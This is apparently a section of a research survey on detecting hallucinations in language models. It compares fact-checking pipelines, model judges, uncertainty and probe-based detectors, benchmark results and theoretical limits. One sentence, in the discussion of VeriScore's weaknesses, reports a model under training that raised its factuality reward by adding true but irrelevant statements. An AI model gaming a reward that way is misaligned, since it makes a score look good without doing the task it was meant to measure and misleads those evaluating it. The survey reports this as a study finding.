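ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore is smaller than its developers' headline results suggest. On 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, VeriScore was slightly better at separating supported from unsupported sentences (74.4% against 73.8%, a difference that could be due to chance). ElementCheck was better at distinguishing sentences that the evidence refutes from those that it neither supports nor refutes.

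Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough check of VeriScore in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 78%, so part of the disagreement reflects claims that are hard to judge. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about one flag in three would be a false alarm if it were used as a detector.

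Amatya and colleagues also varied the steps of the pipeline:

- Two runs on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.
- When they replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, the share of supported claims in long biographies fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the models changed.
- Removing claims that did not address the question lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions. This overstates the problem, because the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

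These changes affected the scores more than any of the five training methods the audit compared. Models can also exploit the weaknesses. One method rewarded a model for supported claims, and the reward rose as the model added true statements that had little to do with the question.

An earlier paper, *FactAlign* (2024), found the source of evidence much less important. It replaced Google with a Wikipedia search inside SAFE and reported very little effect, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two findings are compatible because answers can keep roughly the same order, and so a high correlation, even when every score drops sharply. Amatya and colleagues also limited the evidence to one article per person, the restriction that hurt FActScore.

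### Faithfulness to a supplied document

When a company uses a chatbot to summarise a contract, the detector can check whether the contract supports each statement in the summary, without searching the web.

An entailment model can check a summary directly, taking the document as its first text and a claim from the summary as its second. When the test is for faithfulness, a claim usually fails if the document either contradicts it or leaves it open, since the document supports it in neither case. GraphEval, a method covered in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, 2026), first converts the output into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Curie, born in, Warsaw). It then tests each triple against the document, so it can return the ones that fail.

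A groundedness classifier is a model trained specifically for this comparison, using documents and claims labeled for whether the document supports the claim. MiniCheck, which outscored the proxy detectors on LLM-AggreFact, is an example. RAGTruth's annotators marked the exact words in each answer that conflict with the supplied document or add something it does not contain, so researchers can use the collection to train and test detectors that locate errors within a sentence. However, Wang and colleagues note that AlignScore and similar verifiers lose considerable accuracy on kinds of checking they were not trained for.

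None of these tools can check whether the document itself is correct. If a newspaper article gives 1910 as the year of Curie's Chemistry prize, a summary that repeats the date is faithful and passes, while one that corrects it to 1911 without noting the change fails because the article contradicts it. This is the right result for someone who wants to know what the article says, but a reader who wants to know about Curie needs a second check against other sources.

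*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) evaluates summaries by pooling the source document with web pages and testing each claim against the combined evidence. This avoids penalising a summary for true background information. But a claim can pass with support from only one of the two, so the score does not show whether the summary is faithful to the document, true, or both. Separate verdicts on faithfulness and truth would show this.

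### Language models as judges

A language model makes the final decision in most of these systems, and many detectors use one without giving it any evidence. Bestetti and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of detectors that work without a supplied document. Of these, 17 use a language model as a judge, and 11 of those 17 use no outside source. They warn that such a judge may share the gaps and biases of the model it is checking and so approve the same falsehoods.

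There is good evidence that language models accept too many false claims when they judge them without outside sources. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged its own answers to AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. It rated 81% of them correct without evidence and 64% correct with search results, close to the 63% that matched the answer key. Min and colleagues found a larger gap on biographies. Without Wikipedia, ChatGPT rated 90% of the claims in its own biographies as true, but fact-checkers had found support for only 58%. It also rated 82% of InstructGPT's claims as true, compared with 42.5% supported by the fact-checkers. Bias towards its own writing therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT also accepted plausible falsehoods written by another model.

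Retrieved evidence does not always stop a model judge from accepting an unsupported claim. One biography claimed that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. The small Llama judge accepted the claim even when given retrieved passages, which Min and colleagues attribute to an association between the name and the nationality. A separate check of the wording against Wikipedia rejected the claim because a passage calls him a Canadian architect.

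The form of the question also affects the judge's accuracy. Min and colleagues compared asking the judge "True or False?" with having it generate a question from the claim, answer it from the evidence, and compare that answer with the one in the claim. For InstructGPT's biographies, the direct question gave an F1 score of 79% and the indirect method gave 65%. The generated questions were often vague. For example, the judge turned the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect into "What is Samuel Oboh's job?", got the answer "Vice President", and rejected the claim, although both descriptions are correct.

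Changing the judge can have a similar effect. When Amatya and colleagues regraded short answers with the open model gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o, up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA changed. The largest differences between the tested models remained, but small ones would be hard to trust.

Most measurements of agreement between automated judges and people use biographies and general knowledge, where a careful person with a search engine can settle most claims. They are weak evidence of how well an automated judge would agree with doctors or lawyers in their own fields, where the dispute may be over what can be inferred from a source rather than what is written in it.

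### Detectors that read only the text

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) introduce TokenHD in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. It is a separate language model that reads a question and an answer and scores each token for how likely it is to be part of an error, without using retrieved evidence or the activations of the model that wrote the answer. They trained it to find mistakes in mathematical reasoning. They regard false facts as a problem that search can largely solve, whereas a search engine cannot look up a wrong step in a proof.

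For the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and four other models marked the faulty passages. Models whose marks agreed best with reference labels received more weight. During training, the detector's mistakes on faulty tokens counted for more, because such tokens are rare and it could otherwise do well by flagging almost nothing.

The smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters and outperformed QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size, at locating errors in flawed solutions. On Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, its token-level F1 score was 63.6%, compared with 55.1% for QwQ-32B and 9.9% for the same small model before training. But it also raised more false alarms, flagging between 5% and 11% of the tokens in correct solutions, depending on the test, while QwQ-32B flagged fewer than 1%. OpenAI's o4-mini beat it on both measures. The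 reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so the scores strictly measure agreement with those two models, although human raters gave the labels 4.63 out of 5 for quality.

The detector also performs better on text that resembles its training data. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 64.6% on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to Math-500 but 41.4% on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On two sets of programming problems, it scored 49.4% and 41.3%. Adding code and Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the programming scores to 73.6% and 70.2%, but the score on Gemini's Math-500 solutions rose by only about one point.

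## How the methods compare under one protocol

The scores that developers report for their own detectors do not show which detector is best, because they come from tests with different models, texts and measures. SelfCheckGPT scored 92.5% on GPT-3's biographies, semantic entropy scored 79% in *Nature*, and SAPLMA scored 83% on ready-made statements.

Scores can differ even when the detector, model and questions stay the same. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate detectors, tested length-normalised entropy, which averages the uncertainty per token over several samples. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's AUROC was 62% when the prompt contained only the question and 76% when it also included five worked examples. The base rate, or share of answers that are hallucinated, also varies. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested four small models in three domains and found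 that this rate differed by a factor of 37 between domains, which makes AUC-PR figures impossible to compare.

### The same answers for every detector

*OpenHalDet* (June 2026) removes many of these differences. It tested 16 detectors, including two versions of SelfCheckGPT, on 17 datasets that cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, code, tool use and other tasks. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote the answers, and a fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, answered seven of the datasets. For each question, the model wrote one main answer and five samples at a temperature of 1, and all the detectors worked from these same outputs.

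A language model labelled each main answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention by comparing it with reference answers and, where available, known wrong ones. The developers left abstentions out of the scores. They split each dataset 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent for six of the detectors. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p, so the two rank answers identically. Self-evaluation is a version of P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer.

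| Detector | Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions, Qwen3 14B | Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 68.46 | 64.44 | 55.91 | 54.23 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 73.69 | 62.91 | 64.37 | 58.89 |
| Perplexity | 75.99 | 67.20 | 64.35 | 54.13 |
| Self-evaluation | 71.55 | 73.91 | 63.62 | 61.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.50 | 58.68 | 52.13 | 52.01 |
| SAPLMA | 81.03 | 73.98 | 66.60 | 64.95 |

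The trained probe did best on Llama's answers to questions, and perplexity, the simplest score, beat SelfCheckGPT. On Qwen's answers, self-evaluation matched the probe without needing training. Cherif's experiments partly support that result, since self-evaluation also came first among six methods, with an AUROC of 68.8%.

SelfCheckGPT's score fell eleven points between the two models. Most of the drop came from a few datasets, such as ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam, where the score fell from 72% to 51%. Uniform samples may be the reason, since *The Alignment Tax* often got ten equivalent answers from the tuned Qwen3 14B. But that paper used questions from TruthfulQA, where SelfCheckGPT scored 67% with both models.

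SelfCheckGPT's scores also varied widely around its average. Its NLI version did best on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 92.0%, the highest of all the detectors and just ahead of SAPLMA's 91.7%. On HotpotQA, it scored only 64%. Its TriviaQA score fell to 72% with Llama 3.3 70B, while SAPLMA's fell only to 87%. A good result on a small model may therefore not carry over to a larger one.

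No detector exceeded 68% on summaries with these two models, and most were much closer to guessing. The labels may be part of the problem, because a sound one-sentence summary can include different facts than the reference does. By contrast, SAPLMA reached 93% at spotting wrong tool calls by Llama 3.1 8B, so a single overall score for a detector would hide how much its performance varies between tasks.

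### Unequal starting points

SAPLMA leads partly because it was trained on labelled examples from each dataset, whereas SelfCheckGPT, perplexity and semantic entropy used no labels. A company that checks answers on a new subject may have no labelled examples, and Yao and colleagues found that SAPLMA's score fell by about twenty points when it moved from general questions to biomedical ones.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compare 22 methods in *PARALLAX* and report a similar drop in performance for their own probe, DRIFT, which reads how activations change between upper layers. After training on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, DRIFT scored 80% on other HaluBench examples but 60% on TruthfulQA and 52% on RAGTruth. A version trained on RAGTruth scored 31% on HaluBench, which means it tended to rank sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones.

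*OpenHalDet* also averages the results by level of access, but these averages depend heavily on which methods each group includes. On questions with Llama 3.1 8B, white-box detectors averaged 70.0% and black-box detectors 70.2%. The white-box group includes both CCS at 56% and SAPLMA at 81%, so the similar averages don't mean that access to activations is worthless.

SelfCheckGPT had two disadvantages. The developers did not run the prompt version, which had done best in the original experiments. They also changed the NLI version's formula, as described earlier, and used five samples instead of twenty. The results therefore apply to a modified version of the detector that needs less compute than the original.

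The benchmark may also overstate how well weak detectors work. Its developers used the test data to decide whether a high or a low score signals a wrong answer, and none of their AUROC figures for individual datasets is below 50%. This suggests that they reversed any detector that scored correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones, which turns an AUROC of 40% into 60%. On a small test set, this makes even random scores look useful. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, left only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B. With that few answers, random scores would have an average AUROC of about 59% if every result below 50% were reversed.

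A user has to decide in advance whether higher or lower scores indicate hallucination. Cherif found that three of six methods, including semantic entropy, gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. The test was small, with 600 answers from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but it shows that the usual choice, treating higher scores as signs of hallucination, is not always right.

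### The low score for semantic entropy

Semantic entropy did worse in *OpenHalDet* than in its original tests. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 71%. *The Illusion of Progress*, which also used labels from a language model, reports 83% to 85% for the same model and question set. The average in the *Nature* paper was 79%.

The set-ups differ in several ways. *OpenHalDet* used five samples instead of ten and removed the least likely tokens before sampling, which reduces variety. Its developers also replaced the usual entailment model, a version of DeBERTa, with RoBERTa because DeBERTa did not run on their system. Neither the number of samples nor the entailment model seems enough to explain the result, because SelfCheckGPT's NLI version used the same five samples and entailment model and scored 92% on these questions.

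One possible cause is that semantic entropy, unlike SelfCheckGPT, does not use the answer being tested. Another is that *OpenHalDet* weights each sample by the probability of its whole sequence. If that probability is the product of the token probabilities, small differences in length or wording can give one sample nearly all the weight. Suppose five samples have five different meanings and log probabilities of −5, −9, −10, −12 and −14. The first gets 97% of the weight, and the entropy is only 0.14 nats. With equal weights, it would be 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples.

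These results do not show which difference matters most, because the experiments did not vary the settings one at a time. The score of 62.50% is evidence about this implementation and should not replace the original estimate for the method.

### Answers that the model did not write

Four of the six datasets in *PARALLAX* supply correct and false answers instead of having the model write them, and a detector may learn to separate these answers by their wording. On HaluEval, for which ChatGPT generated the pairs, Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 98% with a score based only on word overlap.

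That calculation uses the reference answer, which a real detector would not have, so it does not prove that the probes rely on the same clue. In a second, more convincing experiment, DRIFT scored 96% on the ready-made answers but only 62% when Llama 3.3 70B wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions.

The models in *OpenHalDet* always write their own answers, which avoids this problem. SAPLMA beats SelfCheckGPT's NLI version in both *OpenHalDet* and *PARALLAX*, but the scores differ. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scored 77% in *OpenHalDet* and 66% in *PARALLAX*, while SelfCheckGPT scored 67% and 54%. Ready-made answers put SelfCheckGPT at a particular disadvantage because it then compares the model's samples with text the model never produced.

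The gap is larger on RAGTruth, where SAPLMA scored 78% with Llama 3.1 8B in *OpenHalDet* but 46% with Llama 3.3 70B in *PARALLAX*. RAGTruth's human labels are for answers that GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models had already written, so the probe was apparently applied to another model's text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu nevertheless describe the dataset as a test of freely generated answers. Their table lists one method at 78% and another at 39% on this dataset, which contradicts their conclusion that all methods scored between 43% and 57%.

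Results were much better on HaluBench, where SAPLMA averaged 88% across twelve models, while SelfCheckGPT's NLI version averaged 56%. Some of SAPLMA's success may come from wording, because the word-overlap score reached 77% on the same dataset.

### Labels that depend on wording and length

Researchers often label answers automatically by measuring how many words each answer shares with a key. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, then combines precision and recall into an F1 score. If the key is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, for an F1 of 0.29. The usual cut-off is 0.3, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the key is "5 March 1912", the wrong answer "5 March 1921" shares two of three words, so it scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

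*The Illusion of Progress* checks how often this happens by having three people judge 200 of Mistral 7B's answers. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" verdicts, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither figure gives a typical error rate. Still, the 74% figure is a reason to be cautious about *OpenHalDet* too, since its labels also come from a language model.

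Changing the labels can remove most of a detector's apparent success. On Natural Questions with Mistral 7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 85.2% with ROUGE-L labels and 58.4% with GPT-4o-mini labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the 27-point difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

When GPT-4o-mini's labels replaced word-overlap labels, all six detectors did worse on average with Mistral, and semantic entropy fell from 78% to 71%. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, perplexity and semantic entropy both improved by about a point. Word-overlap labels are therefore unreliable, but they do not always inflate the results. Abdeen and colleagues also used them to test diversion decoding, so its lead over semantic entropy needs checking with better labels.

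Length explains much of the inflation. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L cut-off, whether or not they were right. A detector that responds to length can therefore predict the labels without detecting errors. EigenScore, a white-box method that measures how much the activations vary between samples, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. After four rounds of repetition, AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 85% to 96%, although the answers contained no new information.

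Wrong answers also tended to be longer under GPT-4o-mini's labels, so length carries some information about correctness. With Mistral, the length of a single answer gave an AUROC of 69%, the same as EigenScore, compared with 64% for perplexity and 73% for semantic entropy. With Llama, length reached 67%, well behind semantic entropy at 77% and perplexity at 78%. These results make length a useful baseline for any new detector, but they do not support using it in place of the better detectors.

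### What the methods cost

*OpenHalDet* timed the detectors with Llama 3.2 3B on one graphics processor, using up to 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows the average time, including the time to generate any extra answers or judgements the detector needs. The timing runs left at most about 20 test answers per dataset, too few for a reliable AUROC, so the last column averages the AUROCs from the main benchmark for the same four datasets.

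| Detector | Seconds per 100 questions | Extra model calls per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 | 67.3% |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 | 72.5% |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 1 | 65.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 441.1 | 5 | 69.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 5 | 58.5% |

SelfCheckGPT took almost a hundred times as long as perplexity and scored two points higher. Generating the samples took nearly all of that time, while comparing them took about 50 milliseconds per answer. Perplexity is therefore the obvious first choice on these tasks for someone who can see token probabilities. A user who can see only the text has to either spend time generating samples or use stated confidence, which took 11 seconds but averaged only 58% across all 17 datasets.

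SAPLMA's short running time excludes the work of collecting labels. Its apparent accuracy also did not carry over to the timing runs, where it had at most 60 training examples per dataset and its AUROC was only 58%. For probes that predict semantic entropy, the listed time of 453 seconds overstates how long they take once trained, because it includes sampling that only training requires.

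## Confident errors that the methods miss

Suppose a chatbot answers the same question ten times and names Sydney as Australia's capital every time. All ten answers mean the same thing, so they form a single group and the semantic entropy is 0. If SelfCheckGPT's entailment model gives each sample a contradiction probability of 0.02, the answer scores 0.02, close to the best possible score of 0. Ten answers of "Canberra" would get the same scores, so no threshold on either score can separate the right answer from the wrong one.

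Semantic entropy can even rank a model that is usually right as less reliable than one that always gives the same wrong answer. If eight of ten answers sampled for the capital of Australia are Canberra and two are Sydney, the entropy is 0.50 nats, but it is zero if all ten are Sydney.

### Repeated errors and model size

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same error. For each wrong answer from greedy decoding, they drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and used an entailment model to compare the meanings. They counted an error as repeated only if the greedy answer and all 15 samples meant the same thing. This rule is strict, since one sample with a different meaning is enough to class the error as scattered, but the low temperature reduces variety and so makes repeated errors more likely.

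The tests covered five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. On SciQ, a set of science questions, scattered errors became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but repeated errors make up a greater share of the total.

To test how well detectors identify these errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets from each set of questions. One had only repeated errors and the other only scattered ones. Both had the same number of errors, and each had as many correct answers as errors. The table shows the AUROC averaged over two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA, and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

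| Detector | Scattered errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 75% | 56% |
| P(True) | 79% | 66% |
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 89% | 75% |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 91% | 81% |
| The same probe plus a probe on a second model | 94% | 86% |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting scattered errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones, where it did slightly worse than guessing. This matches the Sydney example, because repeated errors have an entropy near 0, while some correct answers vary and so have a higher entropy. The probes detected repeated errors better than any other method, so a model's activations contain some information about these errors that its samples do not.

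A detector can also score worse as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 30 scattered and 10 repeated errors per hundred questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. Weighting the two AUROC figures for semantic entropy by these shares gives about 78% for the small model and 67% for the larger one, even though the detector is the same. This effect may partly explain why SelfCheckGPT scored lower on TriviaQA with a larger Llama model in the *OpenHalDet* benchmark.

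A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

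They chose the weight λ on validation data. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ, the first model's probe alone had an AUROC of 82.5% on repeated errors. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 87.9%, with a λ of 0.85. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's activations added nothing. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from using a larger model that knows more science. However, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also raised the AUROC, to 84.5%, even though its own probe was slightly worse than the first model's.

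Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes repeated errors. They suggest that the causes may be common misconceptions in the training data or biases that models acquire in later training.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it gets right in other circumstances. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in one greedy attempt and five samples, then asked them again after a short introduction. In one version, the user sounds like a child who wants help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Bob answers questions from Alice and only needs to pass a test. The models then got some of the questions wrong.

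The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classified as certain. A system that declined to answer whenever the model was uncertain would have let these errors through.

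Instruction tuning made the problem worse. With the child's introduction, about 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. Larger size did not help either. Errors from Gemma 2 27B had the same level of certainty as those from the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it agrees with the results on repeated errors.

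These confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one introduction did so under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

The percentages do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because they cover only wrong answers to questions the model can answer correctly, and one of the introductions was designed to cause mistakes. Simhi and colleagues also excluded cases where the model is certain of a false answer and never gives the right one.

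### Sorting errors by rewording the question

The errors in that experiment disappear when someone asks the plain question. Kim and colleagues, whose audit of definitions appears earlier, use this kind of change as a test. They take a question that the model got wrong and ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, combined with several instructions and five decoding settings. The question then gets one of three labels:

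- Semantic illusion: at least one variant produces the right answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah's ark.
- Confabulation: every variant produces a wrong answer, and none of the answers expresses doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty: no variant produces the right answer, but at least one produces an admission of doubt, such as "I don't know".

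Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The labels depend on how many variants the researchers try, because a new variant can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The measured share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit. Labels from ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all 30 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8).

Kim and colleagues treat a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it consistently. The test does not establish this, because a model can also guess the right answer by luck. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts and a 96% chance in thirty. For the median semantic illusion, 17% of the paraphrases got a right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama, which is not far above one in ten. Kim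 and colleagues did check that the paraphrases do not give the answer away, but this does not rule out lucky guesses.

The test shows whether the model ever answers correctly when the question is reworded. This is different from whether an error is scattered or repeated, which is checked by asking the question again in the same words and seeing whether the wrong answer stays the same. With either kind of error, rewording may or may not produce a right answer, as these examples show.

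| | Same wrong answer in nearly every sample | Wrong answers that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Some variant gets it right (semantic illusion) | The model keeps saying that 3691 is not prime, but gets it right when the question is reworded | The model sometimes names the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes a wrong one |
| No variant gets it right (confabulation) | The model repeats a popular misconception under every wording | The model invents a new birth date for an obscure person each time |

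Comparing samples can catch the errors in the right-hand column, including confabulations, but not those in the left-hand column. Rewording the question would expose one of these, the error about 3691. Neither check catches the misconception, so detecting it requires outside evidence, a second model, or a signal in the activations.

### Fourteen methods tested again

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, including SelfCheckGPT. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and the questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They gave the methods only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels.

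The labels changed greatly when the researchers added one instruction: "If uncertain, say: I don't know." Without it, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With it, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%. So when the prompt allowed it, the models admitted doubt at least once on most of the questions they had always answered wrongly and without any doubt.

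Seven of the methods use uncertainty to detect hallucinations. The table shows the average share of errors they missed and the average hallucination score they gave, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Label | Missed, without "I don't know" | Missed, with "I don't know" | Score, without | Score, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
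| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained once the models could say "I don't know". They gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, and Kim and colleagues conclude that a detector can appear to work well simply by finding answers that already express doubt.

That conclusion is only partly convincing, because each label applies to a question rather than to the answer that the detector scored. A single "I don't know" in response to any variant labels the question as expressed uncertainty, even if the model answered the original prompt without any sign of doubt. A high score for an answer that shows no doubt may be useful, since it could reveal uncertainty that the reader cannot see. To distinguish the two cases, the experiment would need separate figures for original answers that expressed doubt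 and those that did not.

The 50.4% figure is also very uncertain. Its standard deviation across the seven detectors was 33.5 points, so some missed far more than half of the confabulations and others far fewer. It covers only 4% of the errors, on two fairly small models. Miss rates alone also make a detector look good if it flags most answers, right or wrong.

When the researchers grouped the methods by the kind of uncertainty they use, those that read internal activations were best at detecting confabulations. Methods based on doubt expressed in the output were worst at this but best at detecting expressed uncertainty. Each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one group. Still, the result fits the finding that probes score higher than the other detectors on repeated errors.

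Correcting confabulations was even harder. With the "I don't know" instruction, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2% of the confabulations. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, but they also did better on semantic illusions, perhaps because the added material often didn't include the missing fact.

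### Is automatic detection possible at all?

These results concern particular detectors, and a better one might succeed where they fail. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether any detector could succeed, however much computation it used. They build on a model of language learning that E. Mark Gold proposed in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) explains that Gold's learner resembles a child who hears valid sentences but almost never an example of an invalid one, and that nobody tells the learner whether its guesses are right.

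Karbasi and colleagues' version uses a list of possible worlds, each of which is the set of statements that are true in it. One of them, K, is the real world, but the detector does not know which. G is the set of all statements the language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if G contains even one statement outside K.

The detector receives true statements from K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement belongs to any given world on the list and whether the language model can produce it. After each new statement, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, and it does not have to identify when it has reached that point.

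A simple example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose the only statements are "the lamp worked on day 1", "the lamp worked on day 2" and so on. Either the lamp works forever, or it works up to some day n and then fails for good. The language model outputs all of these statements, so it hallucinates unless the lamp works forever.

The detector could receive the statement about day 1 over and over. If the lamp failed after day 1, the detector would never receive any other statement, so it must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. Once it does, the statement about day 2 arrives and repeats until the detector makes the same guess again, followed by the statement about day 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every day's statement appears, so the lamp works forever and the model does not hallucinate, but the detector has wrongly guessed infinitely many times that it does. A detector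 that avoided this mistake would have to fail in some case where the lamp stops working.

By the general theorem, detection is possible for a list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the real world, K, from true statements alone. It is straightforward to show that identification is enough for detection, because a detector that has identified K can check the model's possible statements against it one by one and will eventually reach any false one.

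The other direction turns a detector into a learner. The learner goes through a list of candidate worlds and drops any that lacks a true statement it has already seen. This removes every world that leaves out part of K, but keeps those that contain all of K plus some falsehoods. To remove those, the learner runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a language model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that contain falsehoods, and the first candidate on the list that passes both checks is the real world.

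Dana Angluin showed in 1980 when identification is possible. Each world on the list must contain a finite set of telltale statements that do not all appear in any other listed world that is a proper subset of it. The lamp example fails this condition because no finite set of working days can rule out a lamp that fails later. Karbasi and colleagues describe detection from correct examples alone as typically impossible, because few collections of worlds meet the condition.

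Labelled errors make detection possible. Suppose every possible statement eventually appears with a label of true or false. The detector then only has to check whether the language model can produce any statement labelled false. It will eventually find such a statement if there is one, and otherwise it will never raise a false alarm. This works for any countable list of worlds. In the lamp example, if the model can produce "the lamp worked on day 51", a false label on that statement shows that the model hallucinates.

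Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback and for detectors trained on labelled errors, such as Azaria and Mitchell's probe. The support is weak, because the detector in the proof doesn't generalise from its examples. It works only once somebody has labelled one of the model's false statements, whereas a practical detector has to judge unlabelled answers. It is not yet known how many labelled errors a detector needs or whether it can cope with wrong labels.

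The impossibility result also applies only when the true statements of one possible world are a subset of those of another. If the detector also received true denials, such as "the lamp did not work on day 51", no world's truths would be a subset of another's, and detection would be possible without any labels. The same holds if every statement answers a question with exactly one correct answer, because learning the right birth year, for example, rules out all the others. Detection is hardest for claims that no true statement contradicts, such as an invented court case, since law reports list only cases that took place.

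The theorem also concerns a different task from the one practical detectors perform. Its task is to determine whether a model can ever produce a false statement, and today's chatbots are already known to do so. A user wants to know whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong, and a detector can help with that even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying the easier task of deciding whether the proportion of hallucinations exceeds a chosen limit.

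## Turning a detection score into a decision

To use a detector, the operator of a chatbot has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to answers that score above it. The system can decline to answer, search for evidence and check the answer against it, show the answer with a warning, or hold it for a person to review. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct answers. If the system declines, each false alarm deprives the user of a correct answer. A search only adds time and expense, and it may show that the answer is correct, so it can make sense to set a lower threshold for searching than for declining.

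If the scores are calibrated probabilities of error, the operator can calculate the threshold for review from the costs. Suppose a review costs $2 and an error that reaches the user costs $50 on average. If reviewers catch every error, a review pays for itself whenever the chance of an error is above 2/50, or 4%. Most detectors' scores are not calibrated, so the operator has to label a sample of the system's own answers and count the errors caught and the false alarms at each threshold.

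### How often a flag is right

How useful a flag is depends on the base rate of hallucinations. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers checked by a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers.

| | 5% hallucinated | 73% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught | 40 of 50 | 584 of 730 |
| Correct answers flagged | 95 of 950 | 27 of 270 |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 135 (30%) | 584 of 611 (96%) |
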